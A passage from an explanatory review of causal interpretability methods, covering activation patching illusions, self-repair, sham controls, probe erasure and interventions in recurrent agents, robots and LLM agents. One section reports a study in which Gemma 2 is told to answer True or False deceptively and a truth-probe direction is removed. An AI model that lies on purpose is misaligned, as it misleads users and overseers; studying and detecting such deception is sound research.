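An edit can also change behaviour through a part of the network that plays no role in the situation being studied. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem for patches that replace only one direction of a hidden state.

Suppose M is 2 when there is a hawk's shadow and 0 otherwise, but the policy doesn't use M. A rise in a second number, N, makes the forager retreat, but N responds only to snakes, so it is 0 with or without the shadow. Neither number carries the shadow's effect on retreat.

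Now suppose the researcher patches the diagonal direction, in which M and N rise together. The shadow state (2, 0) has a component of (1, 1) along that diagonal. Copying this component into the no-shadow state (0, 0) sets both M and N to 1, and the forager goes home because N has risen. The patch changes the action because M differs between the two runs and N influences the action. A method that searches for the direction that changes behaviour most can easily find such a combination.

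If the researcher instead copies both numbers in full, the state becomes (2, 0) and the forager stays where it is. When patching one direction changes behaviour but patching the whole component that contains it does not, the researcher should suspect a dormant route. This pattern doesn't prove the route is dormant, because the rest of the component might contain something that opposes a real effect.

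In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and that the illusions found in practice came from how those directions had been trained and evaluated. The dispute is about how to recognise the problem and how common it is. The forager example shows that the problem can occur, and patching the whole component takes very little work.

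### Compensation

McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated. Rushing and Nanda found similar repair in several families of models after removing single attention heads, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overcompensated. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations and can amplify whatever remains after the removal.

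A recurrent network can also recompute what the researcher erased. The puzzle solver in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* repeatedly updates its low-level state using its high-level state and the puzzle. On Sudoku, setting the low-level state to zero at any single tested step reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, but setting it to zero at every step reduced accuracy by 19.3 points. The network probably rebuilt the state after a single erasure.

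On mazes, zeroing the low-level state at one step reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 percentage points. Replacing it with the state from a different maze reduced the share by 43 to 56 points. A researcher who only zeroed the state one step at a time would have concluded that it hardly mattered in either puzzle.

The remedy depends on the kind of compensation. If the network can rebuild a state after an edit, the researcher should repeat the edit at every step where this could happen. If later components react to the edit, the researcher can hold them at their values from the unedited run and see whether the effect grows. Holding them fixed can create an unnatural combination of values, so the researcher should report the effect both with and without this step.

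### Four tests against sham interventions

A sham intervention resembles the real edit as closely as possible but leaves out the information being tested. For the forager, a sham might change M by the same amount as the real edit, but in a way unrelated to the shadow. If the sham has the same effect as the real edit, the effect doesn't depend on the information about the shadow.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, uses shams to support the position that language models reason mainly in their hidden states and only partly in the text they write. Wang requires a candidate hidden state to pass these tests:

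| Test | Pass condition | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal precedence | The state predicts the outcome before the decisive step appears in the text | The state is a by-product of a step already taken |
| Necessity | Removing the state hurts performance more than matched shams do | The state is predictive, but nothing depends on it |
| Sufficiency | Copying the state from a correct run into a failing one helps more than a random patch | The network needs the state but gets no task information from it |
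| Specificity | The effect clearly exceeds that of the strongest sham | Any similar disturbance would have the same effect |

Precedence alone is weak evidence. The forager's unread copy of the shadow comes before the retreat and predicts it, but has no effect on it. A necessity test can show that something depends on the state, though the state might only keep the network running normally, as a power supply does. A sufficiency test checks whether the state can supply what a failing run lacks. Specificity requires the real edit to have a larger effect than the most disruptive or most helpful sham edit, so the result can't come from choosing an easy sham.

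Failing a test doesn't always rule out a causal role. For example, M would fail the necessity test in the forager that needs either the shadow or a high M.

Wang applied the tests to three language models. On arithmetic word problems, the chosen state predicted success early with an ROC-AUC of 0.70. Removing it reduced accuracy by 8.6 points more than the sham did, and patching it into failing runs raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than the sham. The state also passed the tests when the models followed an explicit plan for looking up documents to answer questions, but the differences were smaller, at 5.0 and 2.7 points.

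A further test kept either the hidden state or the written reasoning and corrupted the other. Keeping the state gave better results by 4.9 points on the arithmetic problems, while keeping the text was better by 1.9 points on the questions with explicit plans. A state can therefore pass the necessity and sufficiency tests without being the most important route to the answer.

These results are less conclusive than the tests themselves, because the summary tables give no confidence intervals and "a clear margin" over the strongest sham is not a fixed number. The tests also don't show that a particular cue changes the state, so they don't establish mediation on their own.

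### Random controls in the puzzle solver

A random direction is a common sham. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, erasing the probes' directions had about as little effect as erasing random ones. The researchers erased a direction by subtracting the part of the hidden state along it. Their random controls were *rank-matched*, meaning they removed as many directions as the probe erasures did.

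A rank-matched control is a very mild intervention, because the state has 512 dimensions at each position and a random direction contains on average only 1/512, or about 0.2%, of its squared length. Intervening on the probe directions had no more effect than this weak control, so there is little reason to think that any of them was individually important.

Erasing a probe's direction may not remove the information the probe found, so this result doesn't show that the network ignored that information. When the researchers refitted the Sudoku probes with different random seeds, the directions for the same variable had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71. Erasing one such direction leaves another with about 70% of its length, so a new probe might still recover the variable. Some of the maze probes were 78% to 85% accurate even though their directions were almost unrelated from one seed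 to the next. Before drawing a conclusion from an erasure, researchers should fit a new probe to the edited states to check that the information is gone.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into 2,048 features, then deleted the 50 most active. This reduced Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, but deleting 50 random features reduced it by 3.40. In a version of the network trained with fuller gradient information, the reductions were 29.64 and 29.63 points. Without the random control, a loss of almost 30 points would have looked like strong evidence that the most active features were important.

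The paper concludes that the network spreads its computation across the hidden state, but the editing procedure may offer a simpler explanation. Each edit converts the hidden state into features and back, which loses some information, and the researchers compared the edited network with the untouched one. In one dictionary they examined, 1,799 of the 2,048 features were never active or active less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 would contain only about six of the more active features, so deleting it should have done very little.

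On a third kind of puzzle, deleting the top features *improved* accuracy by 1.27 points, and deleting random features improved it by 1.28. We would expect such similar changes if most of the effect came from converting the state into features and back. Running the conversion without deleting any features would test this directly.

### Removing a truth direction

Removing a probe's direction can have a clear effect on behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave factual statements to Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google language model, and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe direction in layer 20 separated true from false statements with an ROC-AUC of 0.98, and removing that direction flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements.

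They also split the layer's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked these by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They called features near the top of both rankings "shared".

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
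|---|---|
| The full probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| The 16 features closest to the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The first row supports a causal role for the direction, since removing it changed the model's answers. The next two rows show that closeness to the probe is a poor guide to which features drive behaviour. Removing the 16 closest features flipped about half as many answers as removing the shared ones, even though it took away more of the activation's length (13.9% against 5.7%) and moved the probe's reading about three times as far.

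This is partly because a feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its activation multiplied by its alignment with the probe. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 4 contributes 1.2. Ranking by alignment puts the first feature far ahead, even though it contributes much less. Even a feature's correct contribution only measures its effect on the probe's reading. Its effect on the answer also depends on what later layers do with it.

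Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features based on both their alignment with the probe and their activation. Removing these features flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. Only three of them were among the 16 features closest to the probe. Probes can therefore help find causally important features if researchers also consider how active the features are.

The random control is weaker than it looks because it matched the number of features but not the size of the change. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any given moment, so removing them does nothing, and the random sets barely moved the probe's reading. The 18.1% figure was also not compared with a random direction. A fairer control would remove an equal amount of the activation along random directions. The comparison between the closest and shared features is more convincing because the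 edit that removed more had the smaller effect.

That gap arises partly because the researchers selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. To guard against overfitting, they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features still flipped more answers (12.2%) than an equal number of features that ranked highly only for closeness to the probe (8.5%), but the gap was narrower.

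The researchers also checked for general damage by confirming that the model always replied "True" or "False". This check would detect nonsense output but not a greater tendency to say "False". On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The researchers take the consistent direction of these changes as a sign that the features play a causal role.

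The imbalance is partly due to the model having originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. The edit flipped about 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, which still suggests a push towards "False", but a much less one-sided push than the counts of 86 and 4 suggest. The edit did not make the model more truthful, since its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Removing 96 shared features raised the flip rate to 31%, but it fell to 10% when all 126 were removed, because the remaining features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Removing a large group of features can therefore have a small effect because large effects within the group cancel out, even when no other component compensates.

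### Pushing a world model along probe directions

Zhang's main intervention was on IRIS, a network that learns to simulate Atari games by predicting what comes next. In Breakout, a linear probe explained 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position. Zhang pushed the hidden states in layer 5 along the directions of this and other probes, then measured how much the predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ. The correlation between the size of the push and the size of the change was 0.97, which Zhang interprets as evidence that the network uses these representations.

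However, a push in almost any direction could produce this correlation. Let s be the size of the push and D(s) the resulting KL divergence. With no push, D is zero, and it can never be negative, so its graph is flat at s = 0. For small pushes in a smooth network, it therefore grows roughly with the square of s:

D(s) ≈ c × s²

The constant c measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. If the pushes are evenly spread from zero upwards, the correlation between s and s² is √(15/16), or about 0.97. The correlation doesn't depend on c, so a direction that barely affects the output would give the same 0.97 as one that affects it strongly.

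Zhang does not report comparing the probe directions with random directions of equal size, which would be necessary to show that the probe directions are special. The study's controls with an untrained network and shuffled labels apply to the probes' accuracy, not to the pushes. *When Does Reward Teach State?* included random pushes of the same size, so its intervention is more informative on this point.

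The sizes of the changes are more informative than the correlation. At a push of 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle's position and 0.002 for the ball's. The network is about 16 times as sensitive to the paddle direction as to the ball direction, but either effect could be larger or smaller than that of a random direction.

KL divergence also counts every change in the prediction, including irrelevant ones. A better test would push the state until the probe's estimate of the ball's position moves right, then check that the ball also moves right in the predicted frame while the paddle and score stay the same. The Othello experiments measured a specific change of this kind. For IRIS, the evidence shows only that pushing the hidden state along the probe directions changes the predictions.

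### A causal site that linear directions could not control

Even a well-supported causal site may be hard to use for control. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a small transformer (25.7 million parameters) that answers questions about cause and effect. Each problem, or "world", gives the model observational evidence and asks what would happen if someone set a variable to a new value. In some worlds the observed association is misleading, but the model tends to follow it even though a probe can decode the correct causal structure from its hidden states.

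To find where this happens, Xun replaced activations in two of the model's middle layers, at the positions that hold the observational evidence. The replacements came from a counterpart run in which the misleading behaviour was absent. On average, this reproduced 89% of the change in behaviour that Xun got by zeroing the evidence. The result met criteria Xun had fixed in advance, but it applies only to the 48 of 608 worlds eligible for the test. It is also not very surprising that evidence has its effect through the positions where it appears.

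Xun then tried to correct the model without copying activations from a counterpart run, first using a detector to decide when to intervene. This attempt failed, and Xun initially concluded that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping it. The detailed records showed that the detector had not triggered in any of the 2,400 responses that needed correcting, so none of them had been edited. It had triggered in about 7% of the responses that should have been left alone. Researchers should therefore confirm that an edit was applied before interpreting its lack of effect.

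The second attempt removed the detector and added a linear direction to the hidden state every time. To measure the results, Xun fitted a straight line that predicts the model's response from the true causal effect. For an ideal model, the line would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The intercept measures the constant bias towards the misleading association.

| Strength of the added direction | Slope | Intercept |
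|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.382 |
| Half | 0.677 | 0.311 |
| Full | 0.572 | 0.264 |

The intervention fell well short of its target, an intercept of 0.08 or less. Xun describes the change as being in the right direction, but the slopes suggest a less favourable reading. At full strength, the slope and the intercept both fell to about 69% of their original values, as they would if all the model's responses became about 30% smaller. If both kept shrinking in proportion, the intercept would reach 0.08 only when the slope was about 0.17, and by then the model would hardly respond to the true causal effect.

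In worlds with a positive effect, the correlation between the responses and the true effects fell from 0.63 to 0.33. Shrinking every response by the same factor would have left that correlation unchanged, so the intervention seems to have made the model less sensitive to the correct answer as well as to the misleading association.

Xun concludes that linear directions in general are insufficient at this site, but the experiment tested only two ways of constructing a direction, one fixed and one calculated for each prompt, at two strengths. Both averaged over all the evidence positions. The successful replacement changed each position separately, so it could preserve differences between positions that an average discards. A direction chosen in another way, or a separate one for each position, might work better.

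## Extending the test from one decision to a whole episode

Patching M, the number in the forager's memory, at a single decision measures how M affects the probability of retreating at that step. But a claim like "the forager survives because it remembers the shadow" also covers the steps that follow. A forager that retreats moves to a different square, sees different things and stores different information, all of which affect its later choices.

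The effect at one step can therefore be a poor guide to the effect on the episode. Suppose raising M makes the forager leave one step earlier, but the hawk won't arrive for another five steps. The edit has a large effect on the decision and none on survival. Small effects can also add up. Suppose a forager would never retreat without the edit, and the edit gives it a 2% chance of retreating at each step. The forager then has a 64% chance of retreating at least once in 50 steps.

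### How a shadow affects a later action

A shadow at step 1 can affect the action at step 3 in several ways:

- Through memory: the shadow changes the memory at step 1, which carries over to steps 2 and 3.
- Through the environment: the shadow changes the action at step 1, which changes the forager's position, and so what it observes at steps 2 and 3.
- Through both: the shadow changes the first action, the forager sees something new at step 2 as a result, and it still remembers this at step 3.

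M can be involved in all of these, because the first action may depend on M. So whether the shadow's effect passes through M is a separate question from whether the effect then reaches later steps through memory or the environment.

The environment route also violates one of the assumptions behind the natural indirect effect, that the cue changes nothing that influences both the mediator and behaviour. The shadow at step 1 affects the forager's position at step 2, which in turn affects what the forager stores and does next. A researcher studying a whole episode therefore has to specify which values M should take and at which steps.

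### Three ways to run an edited agent

After editing M, a researcher can replay recorded observations to the agent, let it run freely, or let it run while repeating the edit at every step. Two simple foragers show how the results can differ. Each starts three squares from the burrow and, at each of three steps, either moves one square towards it or stays still. In runs with a hawk, the hawk's shadow is visible at steps 1 and 2, and M is high whenever the shadow is visible.

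The *remembering* forager keeps M high for the rest of the episode and heads home whenever M is high. The *trail-following* forager's M drops as soon as the shadow goes. This forager heads home if M is high or if it is standing on a trail, and its first step towards the burrow puts it on one. The table gives the number of steps at which each forager chooses to head home.

| Run | Remembering forager | Trail-following forager |
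|---|---|---|
| No shadow, no edit | 0 | 0 |
| Shadow, no edit | 3 | 3 |
| No shadow, M set high at step 1, observations replayed | 3 | 1 |
| No shadow, M set high at step 1, free running | 3 | 3 |
| Shadow, M set low at step 1, free running | 2 | 2 |
| Shadow, M held low at every step, free running | 0 | 0 |
| Shadow, M held low at every step, observations replayed | 0 | 2 |

In a replay, the researcher feeds the edited agent the observations from an unedited run, whatever the agent does. This blocks the environment route, so the replay estimates the edit's effect on later actions through memory alone. The trail-following forager chooses to head home at step 1, but it then receives the recorded view from its original square, which has no trail, and it stays put. In the free run, the edit caused the other two homeward steps through the environment.

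However, a replayed agent can receive observations that its own actions would never have produced. In the last row of the table, the trail-following forager never chooses to leave at step 1, but it still sees the recorded trail at step 2. The forager therefore appears able to get home without M, although without M it would never have reached the trail.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They studied agents that attempt the same maze or video game level repeatedly and keep their memory between attempts. Once such an agent has settled on a route, its hidden state goes through nearly the same cycle on every attempt. To find these cycles, they recorded the observations from one attempt and replayed them in a loop to a trained network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Most of the resulting stable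 cycles were what they call "ghost orbits", in which the network's actions would not have produced the observations it was receiving. They kept only the cycles whose actions matched the recording.

If the researcher edits the state once and then lets the agent run freely, the experiment measures the total effect of a momentary change, through both memory and the environment. The two foragers give identical results in this design, so it can't show which route the effect took. A small effect also doesn't show that the state is unimportant, since the agent may soon undo the edit. If the researcher sets M low at step 1 only, the shadow raises it again at step 2, and both foragers leave one step late.

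Trained agents may be especially good at recovering in this way. Li, Wu and colleagues ran pairs of episodes that differed only by a tiny disturbance, and measured how fast the gap between them grew or shrank. The gap usually shrank in trained agents and grew in untrained networks. Recovery took much longer in two games with moving enemies or prey, where the agent has to keep reacting to things it doesn't control.

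Repeating the edit at every step measures the effect of holding M at chosen values for the whole episode. Holding M low removes the shadow's entire effect on both foragers, which shows that the whole effect depends on M responding at some point.

Choosing what value to hold M at is harder in longer episodes. By step 40 an edited forager may be on the other side of the arena from the unedited one, so the value of M recorded at that step of the unedited run may not fit the edited forager's location. The researcher can instead update the memory twice at each step, once with the actual observation and once with the shadow removed from it, and use the value of M from the second update. M then reflects where the forager is, but never responds to the shadow.

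### Sharing random seeds

As with a single decision, the edited and unedited runs should start from the same saved moment and use the same random numbers. Otherwise, the hawk may fly off in one run and attack in the other for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Suppose the forager survives 70% of episodes without the edit and 80% with it. If the two runs in each pair are independent, the difference between their outcomes has a variance of 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37. If they share random numbers, the edit might save the forager in 10% of pairs and leave the outcome unchanged in the rest. The variance is then 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the researcher needs about a quarter as many pairs for the same precision.

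Two runs that start from the same seed can still end up using different random numbers for the same event. If the edited forager eats an extra piece of food and the simulator draws a random number to decide where the next piece appears, every later draw shifts by one, and the hawk behaves differently from then on. To prevent this, the simulator can use a separate stream of random numbers for each source of chance, such as the hawk and the food, and tie each draw to a particular step. The researcher should also run the episode twice without the edit and check that the two runs are identical.

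### Mediated Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action at each step, and the reward and next state depend only on that action and the current state. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, add a mediator to this model, a variable that depends on the current state and action and can influence both the reward and the next state.

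The model was developed to study phone notifications sent to medical interns. The action is whether to send a notification, the mediator is the intern's physical activity or sleep, and the reward is the intern's mood. To apply the model to the forager, we can treat the shadow's presence, which the researcher controls, as the action, M as the mediator, and heading home as the reward. The state must then contain everything that carries over between steps, including the forager's memory, because the model assumes that nothing earlier matters once the current state is known.

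Ge and colleagues split the total effect at each step into four parts. For the forager, we start from an episode with a shadow at every step and remove the shadow's influence in stages:

| Effect | What changes at this stage |
|---|---|
| Immediate direct | The current shadow goes, but M keeps the value that the shadow would give it |
| Immediate mediated | M now responds to the absence of the current shadow |
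| Delayed direct | The earlier shadows go too, but at those steps M still takes the values that they would have given it |
| Delayed mediated | M at the earlier steps now responds to their absence |

Each effect is the drop in the average outcome at that stage. After the last stage the run has had no shadow at all, so the four drops add up to the total effect. Whenever M is set as if a shadow were present, it takes the value a shadow would give it in the state the run has actually reached, much as in the double update described above.

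Delayed effects can be larger than immediate ones. In the notification study, both delayed effects were statistically significant and made up most of the total effect, while neither immediate effect was significant. Measuring only each notification's immediate effect on mood would have missed most of what the notifications did.

For both the remembering and the trail-following forager, the shadow's whole effect on the third action is delayed and mediated. The decomposition doesn't distinguish the two foragers, because memory and position are both part of the state, but replaying the observations does. Ge and colleagues' methods are most useful when researchers have only recorded data and must rely on assumptions, such as that no unmeasured factor influences both the action and the outcome. A researcher with a simulator can run each stage directly.

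### Transplanting memory in a maze

The main maze agent in Li, Wu and colleagues' study saw only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it in a 10 by 10 maze. Each time it reached the goal, it went back to the start with its memory intact, so it could use what it had learned to find a shorter route.

The researchers first tested whether the agent's hidden states correlated with its routes. They summarised each cycle of hidden states by its average and each route by a map of the squares near it, then searched for the pairs of directions, one in each set, that correlated most strongly. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7. As a control, they generated random hidden states and adjusted them to produce the same actions. With these states, the correlations fell sharply after the third pair.

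The control is weaker than it looks because the random states were not computed from any observations. An agent's route largely determines what it sees, so the states of any network that retains traces of recent inputs may correlate with the route. An untrained network given the same observations would be a fairer comparison.

The next experiment provides much better evidence about behaviour. The researchers took a hidden state from an agent that had already settled on a good route, put it into the agent's memory at the start of an episode, and let the agent run freely. In two versions, they replaced part of that state with random values before inserting it. They then recorded how long the agent took to settle on the best route.

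| Memory at the start | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Full transplanted state | About 50 steps |
| Dimensions most correlated with the route preserved, the rest randomised | About 50 steps |
| Dimensions most correlated with the route randomised, the rest preserved | About 250 steps |

Only the agent's memory carries over from one attempt to the next, so any benefit of experience has to pass through some part of the hidden state. The test is informative because it identifies which part. General damage to the state is unlikely to explain the result, because randomising the other dimensions did no visible harm.

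Li, Wu and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they call the remaining dimensions "causally irrelevant" for the task. They plot the full distributions of settling times, but they base their argument only on the peaks, which could stay where they were even if the slower runs differed. They also don't state how many dimensions they preserved or how many runs they did.

Because the researchers edited the memory only once, the experiment also can't separate the two routes. A good memory changes the agent's first moves, and these change what it sees and remembers afterwards. The experiment also doesn't show whether the agent needs the correlated dimensions to learn a maze. After the researchers randomised them, the agent still settled in about the usual 250 steps, perhaps because it rebuilt them as it explored. Randomising them at every step would test this. Another useful test would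 be to transplant the memory of a different maze and see whether the agent tries to follow that maze's route.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, measured a more specific change in behaviour in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid, where a bad move can make the level unsolvable. It has a recurrent memory laid out like the grid, but no explicit model of how the game works.

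The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the same for the boxes. Each probe used only the part of the memory corresponding to that square, or to that square and its immediate neighbours. The predictions were accurate, and together they mapped the route the agent was about to take.

When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, the decoded plan became more accurate. The agent cannot change the board while standing still, so the improvement must come from computation in its memory. Forcing the agent to wait blocks effects through the environment without the mismatched observations that a replay can produce.

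To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers added the probes' directions to the agent's memory. At some squares they added the direction for stepping there, and at others the direction for never stepping there. The agent then formed a different plan and carried it out, even when the new path was unnecessarily long. The same method made it push boxes along longer routes.

A damaged agent might wander or get stuck, but it would be unlikely to follow the particular detour the researchers had chosen. Following that detour is therefore strong evidence that the decoded plan helps to produce the agent's behaviour over many steps. After a single edit, the effect might last because the agent keeps the new plan in memory, or because it takes a few steps along the detour and then finds that continuing is the best option from its new position. To distinguish these, a researcher could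 edit the memory, make the agent stand still, and check whether the new plan survives.

### Replacing a robot's internal factors

In *SCULPT-VLA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a closed-loop test on a physical robot arm. The arm's policy takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The researchers trained part of its hidden state to represent three "factors": progress through the task, how the scene is changing, and where things are. The part of the network that produces the movements also receives image features directly, and a separate set of internal values called the action readout.

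While the robot collected fruit, one or all of the factors were replaced with their averages over the training data before each prediction of the robot's movements. There were 90 trials per condition in the familiar set-up, and another 90 with unfamiliar fruit and positions.

| Factors replaced | Success, familiar set-up | Success, changed set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Task progress | 54.4% | 28.9% |
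| Spatial layout | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Scene dynamics | 65.6% | 42.2% |
| All three | 15.6% | 5.6% |

The robot clearly depends on receiving normal values for the factors as a group. The results for individual factors are less certain. Replacing the spatial factor reduced performance by 6.7 points in the familiar set-up, but with 90 trials per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −6 to 19 points, so there may have been no effect.

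Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that mean replacement changes both the content of the factors and the distribution of inputs that the movement network receives. The average of "reaching for the fruit" and "letting go of it" may not correspond to any real stage of the task, and the network never trained with factors that stay constant throughout. Some of the drop from 80.0% to 15.6% could therefore come from unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

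The three separate drops in the familiar set-up add up to 46.7 points, but replacing all the factors together caused a drop of 64.4 points. The factors may partly make up for one another, so that losing one matters less while the others are intact. Replacing three factors with averages at once may also produce much stranger input than replacing one.

The test may also underestimate how much the factors matter. The action readout can draw on the factors earlier in the network, before the point where the researchers replaced them, so information from the original factors could still reach the robot's movements through the readout.

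A better test would replace the factors with values from real runs. The researcher could use values from another run at the same stage of the task, and separately values from a different stage. If success falls only when the values come from a different stage, the agent's success depends on the stage information in the factors. The researcher would still need to change a cue, for example by moving a piece of fruit, to show that the factors mediate its effect.

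The same study also shows why replay scores can't replace closed-loop results. Li, Chen and colleagues scored how closely each policy's predicted movements matched those in recorded demonstrations. On cloth folding in a changed set-up, their policy and a rival called π0.5 scored almost the same, at 0.227 and 0.229. But when the policies controlled the robot, theirs succeeded 37.8% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 22.2% of the time.

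### Bypass routes

A bypass route is any path from the cue to behaviour that avoids the state the researcher is studying. SCULPT-VLA blocked such routes during the middle stage of training, when the part of the network that predicts actions could use the factors but could not access the images or the instruction directly. Allowing direct access during that stage lowered the final success rate from 83.5% to 71.3% on one set of simulated tasks but made almost no difference on another (98.7% against 99.1%).

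In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when a model can bypass its state. They trained language models to predict what a player would see next in text-based games. Each model first writes a summary of the game so far, which serves as its state. A "strict" model must then predict from only the summary and the player's next action, while a "leaky" model can also reread the full history.

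A leaky model can predict perfectly even if its summary contains no information, because it could write the same summary every time and base its predictions on the history. In a strict model, perfect prediction guarantees that the summary contains everything from the past that matters for the next observation.

In the experiments, the leaky models' summaries contained some information, but less than the strict models' summaries. The leaky and strict versions of the largest model predicted about equally well on the more complex situations in the game TextWorld, scoring 0.693 and 0.706 out of 1. But the leaky version's summaries scored 0.425 for containing the right facts, compared with 0.531 for the strict version's.

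The paper's headline 57% improvement in summary quality is a less suitable example. It comes from another game, where the leaky model also predicted much worse (0.356 against 0.728), so its poor summaries did not coincide with good predictions. Gao and colleagues also trained the two kinds of model with different versions of the learning algorithm, so access to the history may not explain the whole gap.

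The difference grew when the models had to predict several steps ahead from their own earlier predictions. With a medium-sized model in TextWorld, the strict version's state was only 5% better than the leaky version's at one step but almost twice as good at nine (0.210 against 0.106). A state that contributes little while the history is available can become a serious weakness over a longer run.

These experiments measured prediction rather than control, but a researcher studying an agent faces the same problem. If the forager could reread a complete record of its observations, it could retreat at the right times even if M were empty, or accurate but unused. Blocking this bypass during training produces a different agent, which has had to learn to rely on M. To find out whether an existing agent relies on M, the researcher has to edit M and leave the bypass open.

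### Tool calls and written memory

Most language agents always have this bypass, because the model can reread the transcript of what it has written and what its tools have returned. The transcript also affects how long an edit to the activations lasts. If the edit changes even one word the agent writes, that word stays in the transcript and can influence every later step. If the edit doesn't change the text, it can persist while the system reuses stored activations for earlier text, as many systems do to save time, but it can vanish when the model processes the transcript again. Researchers should state whether their system reuses stored activations or recomputes them.

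Erasing a fact from the activations once may have little effect if the agent can read the fact again a moment later. To test whether the agent needs the fact, the researcher also has to remove it from the transcript and from any notes or files the agent can open, or repeat the erasure every time the agent reads it.

A change inside the model may also leave the agent's actions unchanged. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied a customer-service agent whose tool calls often use the results of earlier ones, as when it looks up a user and then that user's orders. A probe could identify which calls depended on which with an ROC-AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a baseline that used only the order of the calls. Patching the activations at an earlier call changed what the probe detected at a later point, but the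 agent still made the same tool call. Sun and Kazakov therefore limit their claims to what the model represents.

They also had to choose between letting the agent run freely and replaying fixed sequences of calls. To test whether the probe responds to the structure of the calls or to the particular values passed between them, they swapped an ID number in a tool's output for another valid one. In a free run, the agent might change its plan in response to the new ID, which would change the structure too. They therefore used replay for a second set of tasks. Swapping a value had almost no effect on the decoded structure, but replacing a tool's output with an empty result had a large one.

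Replaying recorded tool outputs works only while the agent makes the same calls as in the recording. If an edited agent searches for a different flight, the recording contains no results for that search, so the researcher needs a simulated service that can answer any call. With real tools, an agent that sends an email or deletes a file changes the starting point for the next run unless the researcher can restore everything, and a live website may change between runs anyway.

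Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, point out that activation patching needs a fixed baseline run, but an agent's context and environment change after every action. A failure may also begin several steps before it becomes visible. They studied a web agent that often tried to use page elements that didn't exist, typically a search box. It seemed to have settled on searching regardless of what the page offered. Their best adjustment to the model's components corrected only 8.9% of these errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions.

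They made these adjustments while the agent was writing the faulty action, when it may already have committed to searching. A researcher could look for the point of commitment by saving the whole system after every step, including the transcript, the files and the state of a simulated website. They would then restart from each saved point, make the same edit and let the agent run freely. If the edit prevents the error when made at step 4 but not at step 5, the agent probably committed between the two. The researcher could then remove what the agent wrote at step 4 from the transcript to test whether that text keeps it to the plan.

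## Choosing the evidence a claim needs

An operator who only wants to know which runs are likely to fail needs much less evidence than a researcher who wants to explain how an agent makes decisions. The table lists six claims about M, the number in the forager's memory, and gives the minimum evidence and suitable wording for each.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|
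| M contains information about the shadow | On new episodes, a simple probe recovers the shadow from M better than it does with shuffled labels | "A linear probe can decode the shadow from M" |
| M predicts retreat | A probe on M, recorded before the choice, predicts retreat in new episodes; the researcher also reports the observation and history baselines | "In this mix of episodes, M predicts retreat within five steps" |
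| M predicts retreat beyond composition | M improves on a baseline that knows the kind of episode, by a margin fixed in advance and across several trained agents | "Among episodes of equal difficulty, retreat is ten points more common when M is high" |
| M affects retreat | Editing M changes retreat more than matched sham edits do | "Raising M by this amount makes these foragers retreat more often in these situations" |
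| M mediates the shadow's effect | The researcher changes the shadow, then swaps M between the shadow and no-shadow runs in both directions | "Part of the shadow's effect on retreat passes through M" |
| The network implements a stated algorithm | The algorithm correctly predicts what happens when the researcher swaps each of its variables between runs | "Under these swaps, the forager acts as the algorithm predicts in 95% of pairs" |

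These claims don't form a strict sequence. An edit can show that M affects retreat even if no simple probe can decode anything from M, and a probe can pass every predictive test on a number the policy never uses. A claim about survival, or any other result of a whole episode, also needs runs in which the edited agent acts freely.

### Matching words to methods

Joshi and colleagues sort common phrases by the level of evidence they imply. "Predicts" and "is decodable from" describe associations. "Causally affects", "mediates" and "is sufficient for" describe the effects of interventions, while "encodes", "represents" and "computes" imply something stronger about how the model works. A trained probe shows only an association, so a researcher who reports from it that the model "encodes" a concept is making a claim two levels above the evidence.

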